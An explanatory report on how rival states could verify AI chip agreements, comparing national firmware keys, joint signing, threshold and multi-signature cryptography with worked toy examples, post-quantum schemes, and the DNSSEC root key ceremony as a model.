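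National keys can protect a chip's owner better than joint signing. If a chip's boot ROM trusts only a Chinese key, Washington cannot order an American vendor to sign an update for it. Unanimous joint signing would also let Beijing block a hostile American update, but it would let Washington block a Chinese repair. With national keys, Beijing can fix its own chips whenever it likes, without showing the flaw to anyone.

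The same arrangement gives a foreign inspector almost no assurance. If Washington checked a Chinese data centre full of AI chips with keys like Hygon's, the certificates would lead to the Chinese vendor's root key, and the reference values would come from the same vendor. A pass would show only that the vendor had approved the firmware, so the chips would pass even if Beijing had told the vendor to sign a version that hid a forbidden training run. Washington could still check the mathematics, because the Chinese algorithms are public, but it couldn't check whether the people holding the keys were honest. Beijing had the same problem with the H20.

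If Washington held the only key instead, it would find the attestation reports more convincing, but Beijing would be running American-controlled firmware in its own data centre. A single national key can protect the owner or reassure the foreign verifier, but not both. The argument for joint signing is that several keys can do both.

A state that replaces the keys in a foreign design with its own national keys still inherits any flaws the designer left in the circuits, and it may lose access to newer designs. The United States put Hygon on an export blacklist in 2019, and AMD said it would license no more technology to the venture. A state that expects to be cut off anyway may find this acceptable. But if every state replaced the keys and did nothing more, each would control its own chips and none could use the others' chips to verify an agreement.

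### Watching the cables and the power supply

Hostile firmware can make a chip report its activity falsely, but training a large model across thousands of chips still requires them to exchange data and use electricity. Baker and colleagues, drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, therefore want states to combine several kinds of evidence, most of which do not depend on the AI chip's keys. They describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. Each layer, if fully implemented, should be able to verify an agreement by itself, with the others as backup.

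| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the chip's activity | Untrusted suppliers, and older chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chip |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements such as power use | Separate trusted computers must analyse the results |
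| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent or false answers | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other states may be unable to check the evidence |

An inspection has to establish whether the declared work happened as the owner described it and whether the owner left anything out. Suppose a company declares a three-month training run. A network tap, which is a device attached to the cables between the company's chips, records some of the traffic. Both states have examined the tap. The company then gives its code and data to a small group of computers that both states have physically secured. These computers repeat parts of the run and check whether the results match the recorded traffic. The inspectors can learn whether the declaration was true without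 taking the model away with them.

Power meters help inspectors detect work that the company didn't declare. If the chips used 9 gigawatt-hours over the three months, and the declared run should have needed 6, the company has to explain the other 3. It might say that its code was inefficient, which is plausible because code often is. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. Inspectors need a good estimate of how efficiently a given job could run, or a company could hide one job inside the supposed waste of another.

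Taps and sensors have two large advantages over checks that depend on the chip's keys. States could fit some versions to chips already in use, and to chips from any maker. China could keep Chinese keys in its chips, the United States could keep Nvidia's keys in its own, and each could still measure what the other's data centres were doing. Those measurements would provide much of the assurance that national keys do not.

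The layers would also limit the harm from a chip designer that abused its authority to sign firmware. Baker and colleagues propose revoking such a designer's keys. If verification depended entirely on those keys, revocation would punish the designer but also leave the states with no working inspection system. With taps and sensors, the states could disregard the chips' reports and continue checking. Somebody would first have to discover the abuse, and the other layers might provide the evidence.

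The value of the backup depends on whether its six layers fail independently. If they did, and each missed one violation in three, only one violation in 729 would get past all six. But a small and loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and a flaw in the trusted computers could spoil the analysis of both the taps and the sensors. If each of those pairs always failed together, the six layers would be equivalent to four, and one violation in 81 would get through. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

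The greatest weakness is that much of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. The staff-based layers could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work. The proposal also concerns work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it would protect less against short or small violations, such as running a stolen model.

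Checks outside the chip still need some keys. A network tap that analyses data is a computer with firmware, and somebody has to decide which firmware it runs. Baker and colleagues count flexHEG devices as one kind of network tap, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They disagree with supporters of joint signing mostly about how much should depend on it. The failure of a jointly signed device is a serious loss if the device is one of six sources of evidence, but it could end the agreement if the device is the only source.

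### The questions in dispute

The choice between these arrangements turns on six questions of fact:

1. **Can several states produce one signature without anyone ever holding the whole key?** Existing chips expect a single signature from the vendor. If states can compute one jointly, a chip may not need to be able to count several. If they can't, joint signing has to wait for chips that can.
2. **Can rivals create and use keys in front of each other, and both believe the record afterwards?** If one of them could secretly keep a copy, a state would have good reason to prefer its own national key.
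3. **Can states divide the attestation keys as well as the firmware keys?** A vendor that lost control of firmware but could still certify imaginary chips would remain able to deceive an inspector.
4. **Can co-signers find out what firmware does before they approve it?** If they cannot, their signatures add delay and little protection, and Nvidia's case for one responsible company becomes much stronger.
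5. **Who could block an update, and what would a deadlock cost?** Vendor custody and national keys both allow quick repairs. Joint signing has to come close enough to their speed that the shared control is worth the wait.
6. **What can a chip's designer still do without any of the keys?** If it can hide a way around the signature check in the circuits, splitting the keys will not stop it, and states will need the taps, sensors and human sources however carefully they sign.

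## Whether a signature can be made without anyone holding the key

Several states can each hold a share of a private key and together compute an ordinary-looking signature, without the whole key ever existing anywhere. Cryptographers worked out how to do this decades ago for older kinds of signature, and more recently they have published practical methods for ML-DSA, an American standard meant to resist quantum computers. If the chip can check more than one signature, rivals may still prefer the simpler option of each signing with its own key.

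### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who ever holds the whole key? | Must the chip change? | Does the signature show who signed? | Can each state use its own algorithm and equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HSM that opens for a quorum | The HSM | No | No, only the HSM's log does | No, all rely on one algorithm and one device |
| Shares reassembled for each use | The machine that reassembles them | No | No, only the records of the meeting do | Each can store its own share, but all rely on one algorithm and one signing machine |
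| Multi-signature | Nobody, because no shared key exists | Yes, it must check and count several signatures | Yes | Yes, if the chip supports each algorithm |
| Threshold signature | Nobody, if the states create the shares jointly | No, if it supports the algorithm | No, only records of the session do | Own equipment, but one algorithm |

Where the table shows that the chip need not change, the chip still receives one signature and checks it against one public key. But Nvidia created the key that its GPUs trust today, and if it divided that key between five governments, none of them could be sure that Nvidia had deleted its own copy. States that want to exclude the vendor therefore need a new key and chips built to trust it.

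The most familiar arrangement is a shared HSM that several people must unlock together. It works well among colleagues, but rival governments would be relying on a device built by one manufacturer and kept in one country. If the device has a hidden way to export the key, requiring several people to unlock it doesn't protect the key.

### Dividing a key with a straight line

Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method of dividing a key in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point. To divide a secret among three states so that any two can recover it, a dealer draws a line whose height at zero is the secret and gives each state its own point elsewhere on the line.

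If the secret is 11 and the random slope is 5, the line is f(x) = 11 + 5x. Arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. State A gets f(1), which is 11 + 5 = 16. State B gets f(2), which is 4, the remainder of 11 + 10 = 21. State C gets f(3), which is 9, the remainder of 11 + 15 = 26.

A and C can now recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which states take part. A's weight is 3 ÷ (3 − 1), or 3/2. Modulo 17, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. A's weight is therefore 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves 10. C's weight is 1 ÷ (1 − 3), or −1/2, which comes to 8. Multiplying the shares, 16 and 9, by these weights gives 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232, which leaves 11, the secret.

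A learns nothing about the secret from its share alone. For each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one slope gives 16 at x = 1, and the dealer chose the slope at random. A faster computer would not help, because A has no way to tell a right guess from a wrong one. For a 3-of-5 rule, the dealer would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

The method protects a stored key very well. Using the key is riskier, because the states have to combine their shares on one machine, which then holds the whole key. If that machine keeps a copy, its owner can sign alone from then on, and the other states may never find out. The dealer who drew the line also had the key from the beginning. Rivals might accept this for an emergency backup, but not for a signature they need every three months.

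### Signing without bringing the shares together

FROST is a protocol that avoids both the dealer and the signing machine. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, set it out for the Internet Research Task Force, a research body linked to the organisation that writes internet standards. (Their document is informational and not itself a standard.)

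FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which use unusually simple arithmetic. The signer has a private key s and picks a fresh random number r, the nonce, for each signature. A hash of the file and some public values gives a number c, the challenge. The main part of the signature is z = r + c·s. The nonce hides the key, and anyone can check z against public versions of r and s. The formula only adds secrets and multiplies them by public numbers. Both operations work on Shamir shares, so each state can compute its own part of the sum.

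The public versions are computed with an operation that is easy to do but that, at full size, no existing computer can reverse. FROST uses elliptic curves for this. A toy version can use powers of 8, taking the remainder after dividing by 103. These remainders repeat every 17 powers, which fits the modulo-17 shares. The private key 11 then gives the public key 23, the remainder of 8¹¹.

Suppose that A and C sign a firmware file under the 2-of-3 rule:

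1. All three states create the key together, once. Connolly and colleagues leave the choice of method open, but in the usual one each state acts as a dealer. A draws the line 4 + 2x, B draws 9 + 6x and C draws 15 + 14x. Each sends every other state the value at that state's position, and each adds up the values for its own position. A adds 6, 15 and 12 to get 33, which leaves its share, 16. The three lines sum to 11 + 5x, but nobody has ever seen the 11.
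2. Each state checks what the others sent. B publishes 8⁹ and 8⁶, which leave 76 and 9. A multiplies them and gets 66, which is also what 8¹⁵ leaves, so the 15 that it received from B was correct. Each state must also prove that it knows its own starting number. Otherwise the last to publish could choose a value that cancelled the others' contributions and left a key that it alone knew.
3. When there is a file to sign, A and C each pick two fresh nonces, d and e, and publish commitments to them, 8ᵈ and 8ᵉ. A picks 3 and 5, and C picks 7 and 2. The nonces will hide the shares, and the commitments stop either state from changing its nonces later.
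4. Both states hash the file, the public key and the whole list of commitments to get a binding factor ρ for each signer. Say these are 4 for A and 6 for C. The binding factors tie the nonces to this file and this group of signers. In some earlier protocols without them, a cheat could open many signing sessions at once, choose its commitments after seeing everyone else's, and combine the replies into a signature on a file that nobody had approved.
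5. The commitments and binding factors give a joint public nonce, here 61. Hashing it with the public key and the file gives the challenge c, say 2.
6. Each signer computes a partial signature, zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c, where sᵢ is its share and λᵢ is its Shamir weight. For A this is 3 + 5 × 4 + 10 × 16 × 2 = 343, which leaves 3. For C it is 7 + 2 × 6 + 8 × 9 × 2 = 163, which leaves 10. Both then delete their nonces.
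7. A coordinator, who needs no secrets, adds 3 and 10. The signature is the pair (61, 13).
8. The chip raises 8 to the power 13 and gets 30. It also multiplies 61 by the square of the public key, 23, and gets 30 again, so it accepts the file.

The weights in step 6 make the two shares add up to the key inside the formula, although neither state sends its share to anyone. The chip cannot detect that there were two signers. With suitable settings, FROST's signatures pass the normal check for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme, so a chip that already supports Ed25519 would need no new code.

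### What a cheating signer can still do

A signer that wants to stop an update can send an invalid partial signature. The final check will fail, but the others can find the culprit by testing each partial signature against the public version of its signer's key share. A signer can also refuse to answer. The protocol cannot prove who refused, but the other states will presumably notice. FROST needs every chosen signer to follow the protocol, although Connolly and colleagues mention an add-on called ROAST that keeps going when some do not. ROAST cannot help if every state must sign, because nobody can replace a missing signer.

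Forging a signature is much harder. Even if a cheat controls the coordinator and one fewer signer than the rule requires, the others' shares stay safe. The cheat's best chance is a fault in someone else's equipment. If A's device used the same two nonces for three different signatures, anyone watching could solve the three resulting equations for the nonces and A's share. This could happen if the device's random-number generator failed, or if an engineer restored the device from a backup that still held old nonces. Each state therefore has a strong reason to build or inspect its own signing device, and FROST allows it to do so.

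Threshold signatures also conceal who signed. If A and C approve a hostile update under the 2-of-3 rule, the signature could equally have come from any two of the three states. B knows that it didn't take part but can't prove this from the signature. The states could keep signed records of each session, but A and C would be unlikely to hand over theirs. A unanimous rule avoids this problem because all three states must sign to produce a valid signature.

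### Why RSA splits easily and ECDSA does not

Nvidia's H100 requires RSA signatures on its firmware, which FROST cannot produce. But RSA signing is easy to divide. In the toy example from the beginning, the secret exponent was 7, and the signature on the hash 4 was 16. That exponent can be split into 3 for one state and 4 for the other. The first state computes 4³, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, and the second computes 4⁴, which leaves 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 and dividing by 33 leaves 16, the same signature as before.

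With RSA, the difficult step is creating the key, which requires choosing two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can compute the private key. Several parties can generate the product together without any of them learning the primes, but this takes much more work than creating a FROST key. They cannot do this for Nvidia's existing key, because Nvidia already knows its primes.

ECDSA, the elliptic-curve scheme that many chips use to check firmware, is awkward in a different way because its main formula, unlike Schnorr's, divides by a secret and multiplies two secrets together. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) gives the formula as s = k⁻¹·(e + r·d), where e comes from the hash of the file, d is the private key, k is the secret nonce and r is a public number derived from k.

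The states cannot invert a secret, or multiply two secrets, by working on their shares separately. For example, modulo 17, the inverses of 2 and 3 are 9 and 6, which add up to 15, but the inverse of 2 + 3 is 7. If one state holds k₁ and d₁ and the other holds k₂ and d₂, the product (k₁ + k₂)(d₁ + d₂) includes k₁ × d₂, and neither state knows both numbers. The states need a further protocol to compute such terms without revealing their shares. Many versions use Paillier encryption, which lets one party do arithmetic on a number it cannot read. Each party then has to prove that its encrypted numbers have the right form, because a malformed one can make the other party's reply leak part of its share.

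Software developers got these proofs wrong. In August 2023 Fireblocks, a company that protects cryptocurrency, disclosed a group of flaws it named BitForge. In common versions of two threshold ECDSA protocols, GG18 and GG20, participants did not check that each other's Paillier keys were properly constructed, so one dishonest participant could extract the whole private key over a series of signatures. Some software for a third protocol, Lindell17, carried on after failed signatures when it should have stopped, which also leaked the key. The same month Verichains, a security firm, presented TSSHOCK, a set of attacks on other proofs in threshold ECDSA software. Some libraries had shortened a proof to save time and some had hashed its inputs ambiguously, which again let one participant recover the whole private key.

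Affected wallet providers, including Coinbase, released fixes. At least seven teams have since proposed versions of threshold ECDSA to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which requires a proof of security against actively cheating participants and a public reference implementation. These requirements should catch some mistakes, but the episode is still a warning for governments. A threshold protocol requires each state's device to run calculations on its secret share using numbers that its rivals chose, whereas a multi-signature only requires it to sign the hash of a file.

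### Letting the chip check several signatures

Multi-signatures avoid nearly all of this mathematics, but someone would have to build a chip that can check them. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, comes close to meeting this need. A root of trust is the small part of a larger chip that checks firmware and attests to the rest of the chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open hardware, publishes it.

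Caliptra checks its own firmware against the keys of two parties, the chip's vendor and its owner, which is typically a cloud company. The CHIPS Alliance's main specification calls this "dual signature verification of equal imposition". Fuses hold a 384-bit hash of the vendor's public keys, according to the CHIPS Alliance's boot ROM specification, and a separate register holds a hash of the owner's. The firmware arrives with both parties' public keys and signatures. The boot ROM hashes the keys, compares the results with the stored values and then checks the signatures. To load hostile firmware onto an owner's chips, a vendor would therefore also need the owner's key.

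Ordinary companies choose to use this 2-of-2 rule, which is good evidence that joint signing is practical but much weaker evidence that it can work between rivals. An American vendor and an American cloud company are both subject to American law, so one government could order both to sign. The hashes of the two keys are also stored differently. The factory fixes the vendor's hash in fuses, but the owner's hash is held in a register that loses its contents when the power goes off, so something has to load it again at each start. If Washington had the vendor's role and Beijing the owner's, Beijing would want to know exactly what loads that register.

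Adding more signers would not take much space. Five 384-bit hashes take up 240 bytes, and the chip could instead store a single hash of a table listing all five keys and the required number of signatures. The chip would then count valid signatures, much as Petrie and Aarne propose for flexHEG.

Cheap hardware can already check that firmware has enough signatures. Tolkachev, in *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority*, demonstrated a bootloader (the program that checks and starts the firmware) that requires M of N separate ECDSA signatures. It runs on an STM32F4, an ordinary microcontroller with little memory and no special security module. A listener asked what would stop firmware with two valid signatures from overwriting the bootloader and the keys stored in it. Nothing on that chip would prevent this. Tolkachev replied that he had designed the system for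 people who share an interest in its security and are "not expected to fight or compete against each other".

Rival states are expected to use firmware to tamper with the table of approvers, so their chips would have to store it where running firmware cannot change it, such as in fuses, the boot ROM or memory that the hardware locks before the firmware starts.

Multi-signatures and threshold signatures can also be combined. If smaller states joined as a bloc, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, they could hold shares of one key and sign with FROST, and the chip would count the result as one signature. The large powers, which trust each other least, would each keep a whole key.

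### Firmware signatures and quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key for RSA, ECDSA and Schnorr signatures. No such machine exists yet, but a key in a boot ROM has to stay safe for as long as the chip is in use. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, gives the agency's proposed timetable, which would deprecate RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA (a close relative of Schnorr) after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. A chip that goes on sale in 2029 could easily still be running in 2035.

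The most conservative replacements rely only on hash functions. In the simplest version, the signer creates two secret numbers for each bit of the message and publishes the hashes of all of them. To sign, it reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the published hashes. The signer can use these secrets for only one message. If it signs both 01 and 10 with the same secrets, it reveals all four numbers, and a forger can sign 00 or 11.

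LMS and XMSS, two NIST-approved schemes, refine this idea by combining many one-time keys under a single short public key. The signer must record which one-time keys it has used and never reuse one. NIST calls such schemes stateful. SLH-DSA, a later standard, removes the need for a record but has much larger signatures.

A record that must never go backwards is awkward for most purposes, but it suits firmware. Four routine versions a year come to 40 in a decade, so a set of 1,024 one-time keys would leave plenty for emergencies. Looking after the key is harder. If an HSM failed and its operators restored last year's backup, the HSM might reuse a one-time key. Poschmann (2025), in *Quantum-Safe Secure Boot*, noted that the rules did not allow backups of LMS keys, and that no practical HSM for LMS or XMSS was available as of January 2025. Poschmann works for PQShield, which sells post-quantum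 cryptography, but the lack of backups is a real problem, because a state that lost its only key in a fire could not restore it.

Hash-based signatures are also poorly suited to threshold signing, because hashing the shares of a number does not give shares of its hash. Brandão and Peralta do not expect anyone to find an efficient general method for the standard schemes, but they suggest that the parties could begin with shares of every one-time key and reveal only the pieces that a particular message requires. Someone would have to prepare those shares, though, and that dealer would know all the keys. Multi-signatures avoid this problem because each state generates its own one-time keys and keeps its own record.

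### Splitting ML-DSA

ML-DSA is easier to use because the signer needs no record of past signatures. Its security relies on problems about lattices, grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, that seem to be hard even for a quantum computer. Its main formula, z = y + c·s, looks almost like Schnorr's, with a random mask y hiding the secret key s. But in ML-DSA all the numbers have to be small, and with a small mask, z can leak information about s.

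Suppose the mask is always between −100 and 100, and z comes out as 103. Anyone who sees z knows that the secret part contributed at least 3. An ML-DSA signer therefore discards any result too close to the edge and tries again with a new mask, so a signature takes four or five attempts on average. This is easy for one signer, but a group has to agree to discard an attempt without showing it to anyone, because rejected attempts can leak information about the secret.

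Celi, del Pino and colleagues found a practical way around this for up to six signers, described in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*. Each signer tests its partial signature and releases it only if it is safe. The group then checks only that the sum fits the standard format. The key is split into small shares, because large ones would make more attempts fail, and the signers run several attempts in parallel. Each signer sends on average between 21 kilobytes and about 1 megabyte per signature, and an attempt with signers on different continents takes less than a second. An unmodified ML-DSA verifier accepts the result, and the signers can create the key without a dealer.

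It also stays secure when most of the signers are dishonest, as long as there are fewer dishonest signers than the number required to sign. This matters to rivals because, under a unanimous rule among five states, each state has to assume that the other four might collude against it. Quorus, another threshold version of ML-DSA, works for any number of signers but needs an honest majority. According to Celi and colleagues, signing with Quorus takes 23 to 79 rounds of messages. Governments that sign four times a year could tolerate 79 rounds, but they would find it much harder to guarantee an honest majority.

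*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) cuts the online exchange to one or two rounds for any number of signers. The two-round version also needs an honest majority, with at least 2T − 1 parties if T have to sign. Five states could use it for a 3-of-5 rule, but a unanimous rule for five would need nine parties. The one-round version allows any rule but relies on a trusted enclave, a protected area inside a processor. This brings back the problem the states were trying to escape, because they would have to trust whoever made the processor.

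TALUS also limits how often the signers can use a key. The masks in this kind of scheme are sums of several random numbers, so middling values are more common than extreme ones and each signature leaks a little information. Kao and Chang show that at one standard security level an attacker could recover the key after about 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) signatures. To guard against a second leak, they require a new key after about 2¹⁴ (16,384) signatures. Firmware would never reach that limit, but signing separate operating licences for 20,000 chips would exceed it in a single round. The states could not replace a key that the factory had fixed in the boot ROM, so licences would need a different key or a different scheme.

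None of this is a standard yet. In January 2026 NIST called for threshold schemes, with complete packages due by 19 October and a first report in about 2027. Each team had to present a preview before submitting. NIST lists 60 previews from three phases, with the last talks on 13 October 2026. They include FROST, TALUS, Quorus, several kinds of threshold ECDSA, two hash-based schemes and *Mithril*, which Niot (2026) presented as the protocol from the paper by Celi and colleagues. In November NIST had still not confirmed new deadlines for the packages. The call is meant to collect and analyse reference material, which may lead to recommendations, so a chip designer who wants an official threshold standard will probably have to wait years.

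### Whose algorithm to trust

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, so a Chinese official might reasonably hesitate to let its standards protect Chinese data centres. NIST has given other governments some cause for suspicion. Until 2014 it recommended Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator whose constants came from the National Security Agency (NSA). Anyone who knew how the NSA had chosen them might have been able to predict the generator's output.

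Similar doubts surrounded the elliptic curves that most ECDSA users rely on. The NSA supplied them for a standard adopted in 2000, along with unexplained numbers called seeds. A hash of each seed determines part of the curve, so the designer can't pick that part directly. But a designer who knew of a rare, secret weakness could have tried different seeds until one produced a weak curve.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that its model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random-number generator started from a computer's clock. This makes a back door much less plausible, because there is little sign that anyone searched for weak curves. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result, so Beijing does not have to rely on an American company's claim alone.

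The answer was reassuring but came 26 years late, so a state that had to approve a boot ROM in 2010 or 2020 would have had to decide without it. Rivals designing a new chip could avoid such doubts by generating any unexplained constants together. Each state would publish the hash of a random number, then reveal the number, and the constant would be derived from all the numbers combined. One honest state would be enough to prevent the others from choosing the result.

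HAWK is a more worrying case, because nobody had suspected it. It was a lattice-based signature scheme, and in May 2026 NIST advanced it to the third round of a competition for additional standards, one of nine candidates left after 18 months of evaluation. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. A model working with one researcher had found it in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. (A team still presented a threshold version of HAWK to NIST that autumn.)

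Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its withdrawal harmed no one. If a factory had put it into boot ROMs as the only accepted scheme, those chips could never have switched to another. Anthropic published its attack, but a government that found one against a rival's chips might prefer to keep it secret and use it. HAWK's failure shows that two years of expert review can miss a serious flaw, and that finding such flaws has become fairly cheap. It does not show that ML-DSA, which has had much longer scrutiny, is weak.

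Threshold signatures are vulnerable to a break in the signing algorithm because all the signers use the same one, and anyone who breaks it can forge the joint signature without any of the shares. With multi-signatures, each state can choose its own algorithm, and an attacker who breaks one can forge only the signatures of the states that use it. Under a unanimous rule, the attacker would have to break every algorithm in use. Under a 3-of-5 rule, breaking one algorithm would be enough if three states used it, so the treaty should keep the number of approvers that depend on any one algorithm below the number of approvals required.

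Even friendly governments disagree about which signature algorithms to use. Poschmann reported that American, British and Australian agencies favoured moving entirely to post-quantum algorithms, while French and German agencies wanted hybrids, in which a traditional signature and a post-quantum one must both be valid. A multi-signature could satisfy everyone by letting each state use its own choice. The United States could sign with ML-DSA alone, France with ML-DSA and ECDSA, and China with a Chinese scheme.

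But the chip would have to support them all, and mistakes in boot ROM code are serious because nobody can correct them. Poschmann says a hybrid also roughly doubles the time that an ML-DSA check adds to start-up. Designers have so far settled for two algorithms at a time. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes an open root-of-trust chip that combines ECDSA with SLH-DSA. In Caliptra 2.1, according to the CHIPS Alliance, a fuse selects either ML-DSA or LMS as the post-quantum scheme for checking firmware.

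It is therefore safest to layer the algorithms. The boot ROM could do nothing more complex than check each state's hash-based signature on a small second program. If Beijing distrusted the American hash function, the design could use the Chinese SM3 instead, or require both. The second program would hold the other algorithms, check routine updates and count the signatures. When one of those algorithms failed, as HAWK did, the states could jointly replace the program without replacing the chips.

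## Whether key ceremonies work between rivals

Whichever kind of signature rival states choose, they must create keys and use them every few months. Organisations with valuable keys do this in a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed procedure that lets people who weren't in the room check afterwards that nobody copied the key or signed the wrong thing. The best-documented ceremony protects the internet's address book and has worked for 16 years, but its participants broadly trust one another. Gustavus Simmons, an American mathematician, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s on a harder version of the problem, in which each of two governments assumed that the other would cheat.

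### The key behind the internet's address book

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. Anyone who can forge the answers can send visitors to a false site, so a set of extensions called DNSSEC adds signatures. The root's signature authenticates the keys of .org, and .org's signature authenticates the keys of example.org. A resolver, the program that looks up names for users, checks this chain starting from a public key it already has, the root key signing key. This key serves much the same purpose as the vendor's public key in a chip's boot ROM.

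ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the private half of the root key. An ICANN affiliate runs the ceremonies under the name IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. Verisign, an American company, has a separate key. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), ICANN's key signs only the DNSSEC keys, and Verisign's signs all the other records in the root. Verisign uses a new set of keys each quarter, so ICANN needs its key only about four times a year. States would sign firmware about as often if each update lasted three months.

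ICANN keeps copies of its key in two buildings, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, which take turns hosting the ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules. Each building has its own hardware security modules (HSMs) and its own seven crypto officers, who are volunteers with no affiliation to ICANN or Verisign. An HSM signs only after three of the seven officers have unlocked it. One safe holds the HSMs and the signing computer. Another holds the officers' smart cards in safe deposit boxes, and the officers carry the keys to those boxes.

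Seven other volunteers, the recovery key shareholders, each take home a share of the key that encrypts the backups. Any five of them can rebuild that key. They would be needed only if a disaster wiped the HSMs, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share. Five dishonest shareholders could not sign anything by themselves, because the encrypted backups stay in the two buildings.

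### One signing, from request to record

On 12 November 2026 the participants met in Culpeper to sign Verisign's keys for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) assigns the roles, which include an administrator, safe controllers, and witnesses from inside and outside the organisation. A ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. Verisign creates its keys in advance and sends ICANN a signing request. The request divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and lists the public keys for each.
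2. The administrator reads the script aloud, step by step. A witness writes down when each step happens and notes any departure from the script.
3. The controllers open the safes and take out the equipment, which is in sealed bags. Everyone compares the serial number on each bag with the number in the record of the last ceremony there.
4. The administrator starts a computer that has no hard disk and no network connection. It runs from a removable copy of an operating system that IANA publishes, and the participants check the copy's hash.
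5. Three officers take their cards from their boxes, and the HSM reads the cards one at a time. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA prints in its policy. The protection comes from the locks and the witnesses.
6. The administrator loads Verisign's request. The computer checks that it comes from the holder of the previous quarter's keys and displays its hash. A Verisign representative reads out the hash of the company's own copy, and everybody compares the two.
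7. The HSM signs the keys for each slot. No signature is valid for more than 21 days.
8. The participants switch off the HSM, seal everything in new bags, record the new serial numbers and lock the safes.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) publishes the record of the November ceremony, including the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the operating system with its hash, and logs from the computer and the HSM. According to the times in the log names, the first signing came 85 minutes after the ceremony began. ICANN was replacing its root key and wanted alternatives ready, so three more signings followed within 15 minutes. One set of signatures was for moving to the next stage, one for staying at the current stage and two for backing out.

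External auditors also examine the operation. IANA (2026) reported that the audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions.

### Smart cards in ordinary HSMs

Banks and companies that issue website certificates use similar card quorums. A typical HSM lets its owner require, for example, any three of five smart cards before it uses a key. On some models the cards work like passwords, while on others they hold shares of an encryption key, so the HSM cannot load the signing key until enough cards are present. The root operation uses both approaches, with cards to unlock the HSM and shares to recover the backups.

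In a company, however, all the cardholders usually have the same employer, who can tell them what to approve and replace anyone who refuses. A quorum protects the employer against one dishonest or careless employee, but it doesn't protect anyone else against the employer. ICANN reduced this problem by recruiting cardholders from outside the organization.

Both arrangements still depend on the HSM's maker, which normally signs the firmware that enforces the card rule. The cards also unlock the device for a whole session, during which it signs whatever the attached computer submits. The officers therefore have to watch the computer, and IANA requires enough of them to stay in the room while the HSM is active.

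### A jammed safe, a pandemic and an abandoned key

In February 2020, staff preparing a ceremony in El Segundo found that one of the two safes would not open. A locksmith had to drill through it, and the ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late. The delay did no harm because the signatures already in use remained valid for weeks.

Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. In April 2020 a small group of staff met in El Segundo and opened the deposit boxes with keys that several officers had mailed to them. The officers watched by video. To avoid meeting again soon, the staff signed Verisign's keys for three quarters instead of one. IANA had changed its policy that month to allow extra signatures, which ICANN withholds until closer to the dates they cover. Normal ceremonies did not resume until 2022.

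The next problem was hardware support. IANA generated a new root key in April 2023 and copied it to the second site in July, but the maker was about to stop supporting that model of HSM. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that the key would have been needed for longer than its hardware would last. ICANN abandoned the key, switched to HSMs from another maker and generated a replacement key on 26 April 2024. The policy now covers two product lines, Keyper and Thales Luna. It requires the highest of four security levels under the older American standard, but only the third level under the newer one.

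ICANN could drop the 2023 key easily because resolvers were not yet using it. If five states had already put their public keys in a boot ROM, any state whose HSM became obsolete would have to move its private key to another model or lose its ability to sign. HSM makers deliberately make such moves difficult, so the states would need to test moving a private key between different makers' HSMs before the factory fixed their public keys in the chip.

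### The changeover of October 2026

To replace the root key, ICANN also had to get the new public key into resolvers worldwide. It published the new key in the root on 11 January 2025, signed with the old key. Many resolvers add a new key automatically once they have seen it there, properly signed, for 30 days. Others get it from their software's maker. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that the new key took over the signing on 11 October 2026.

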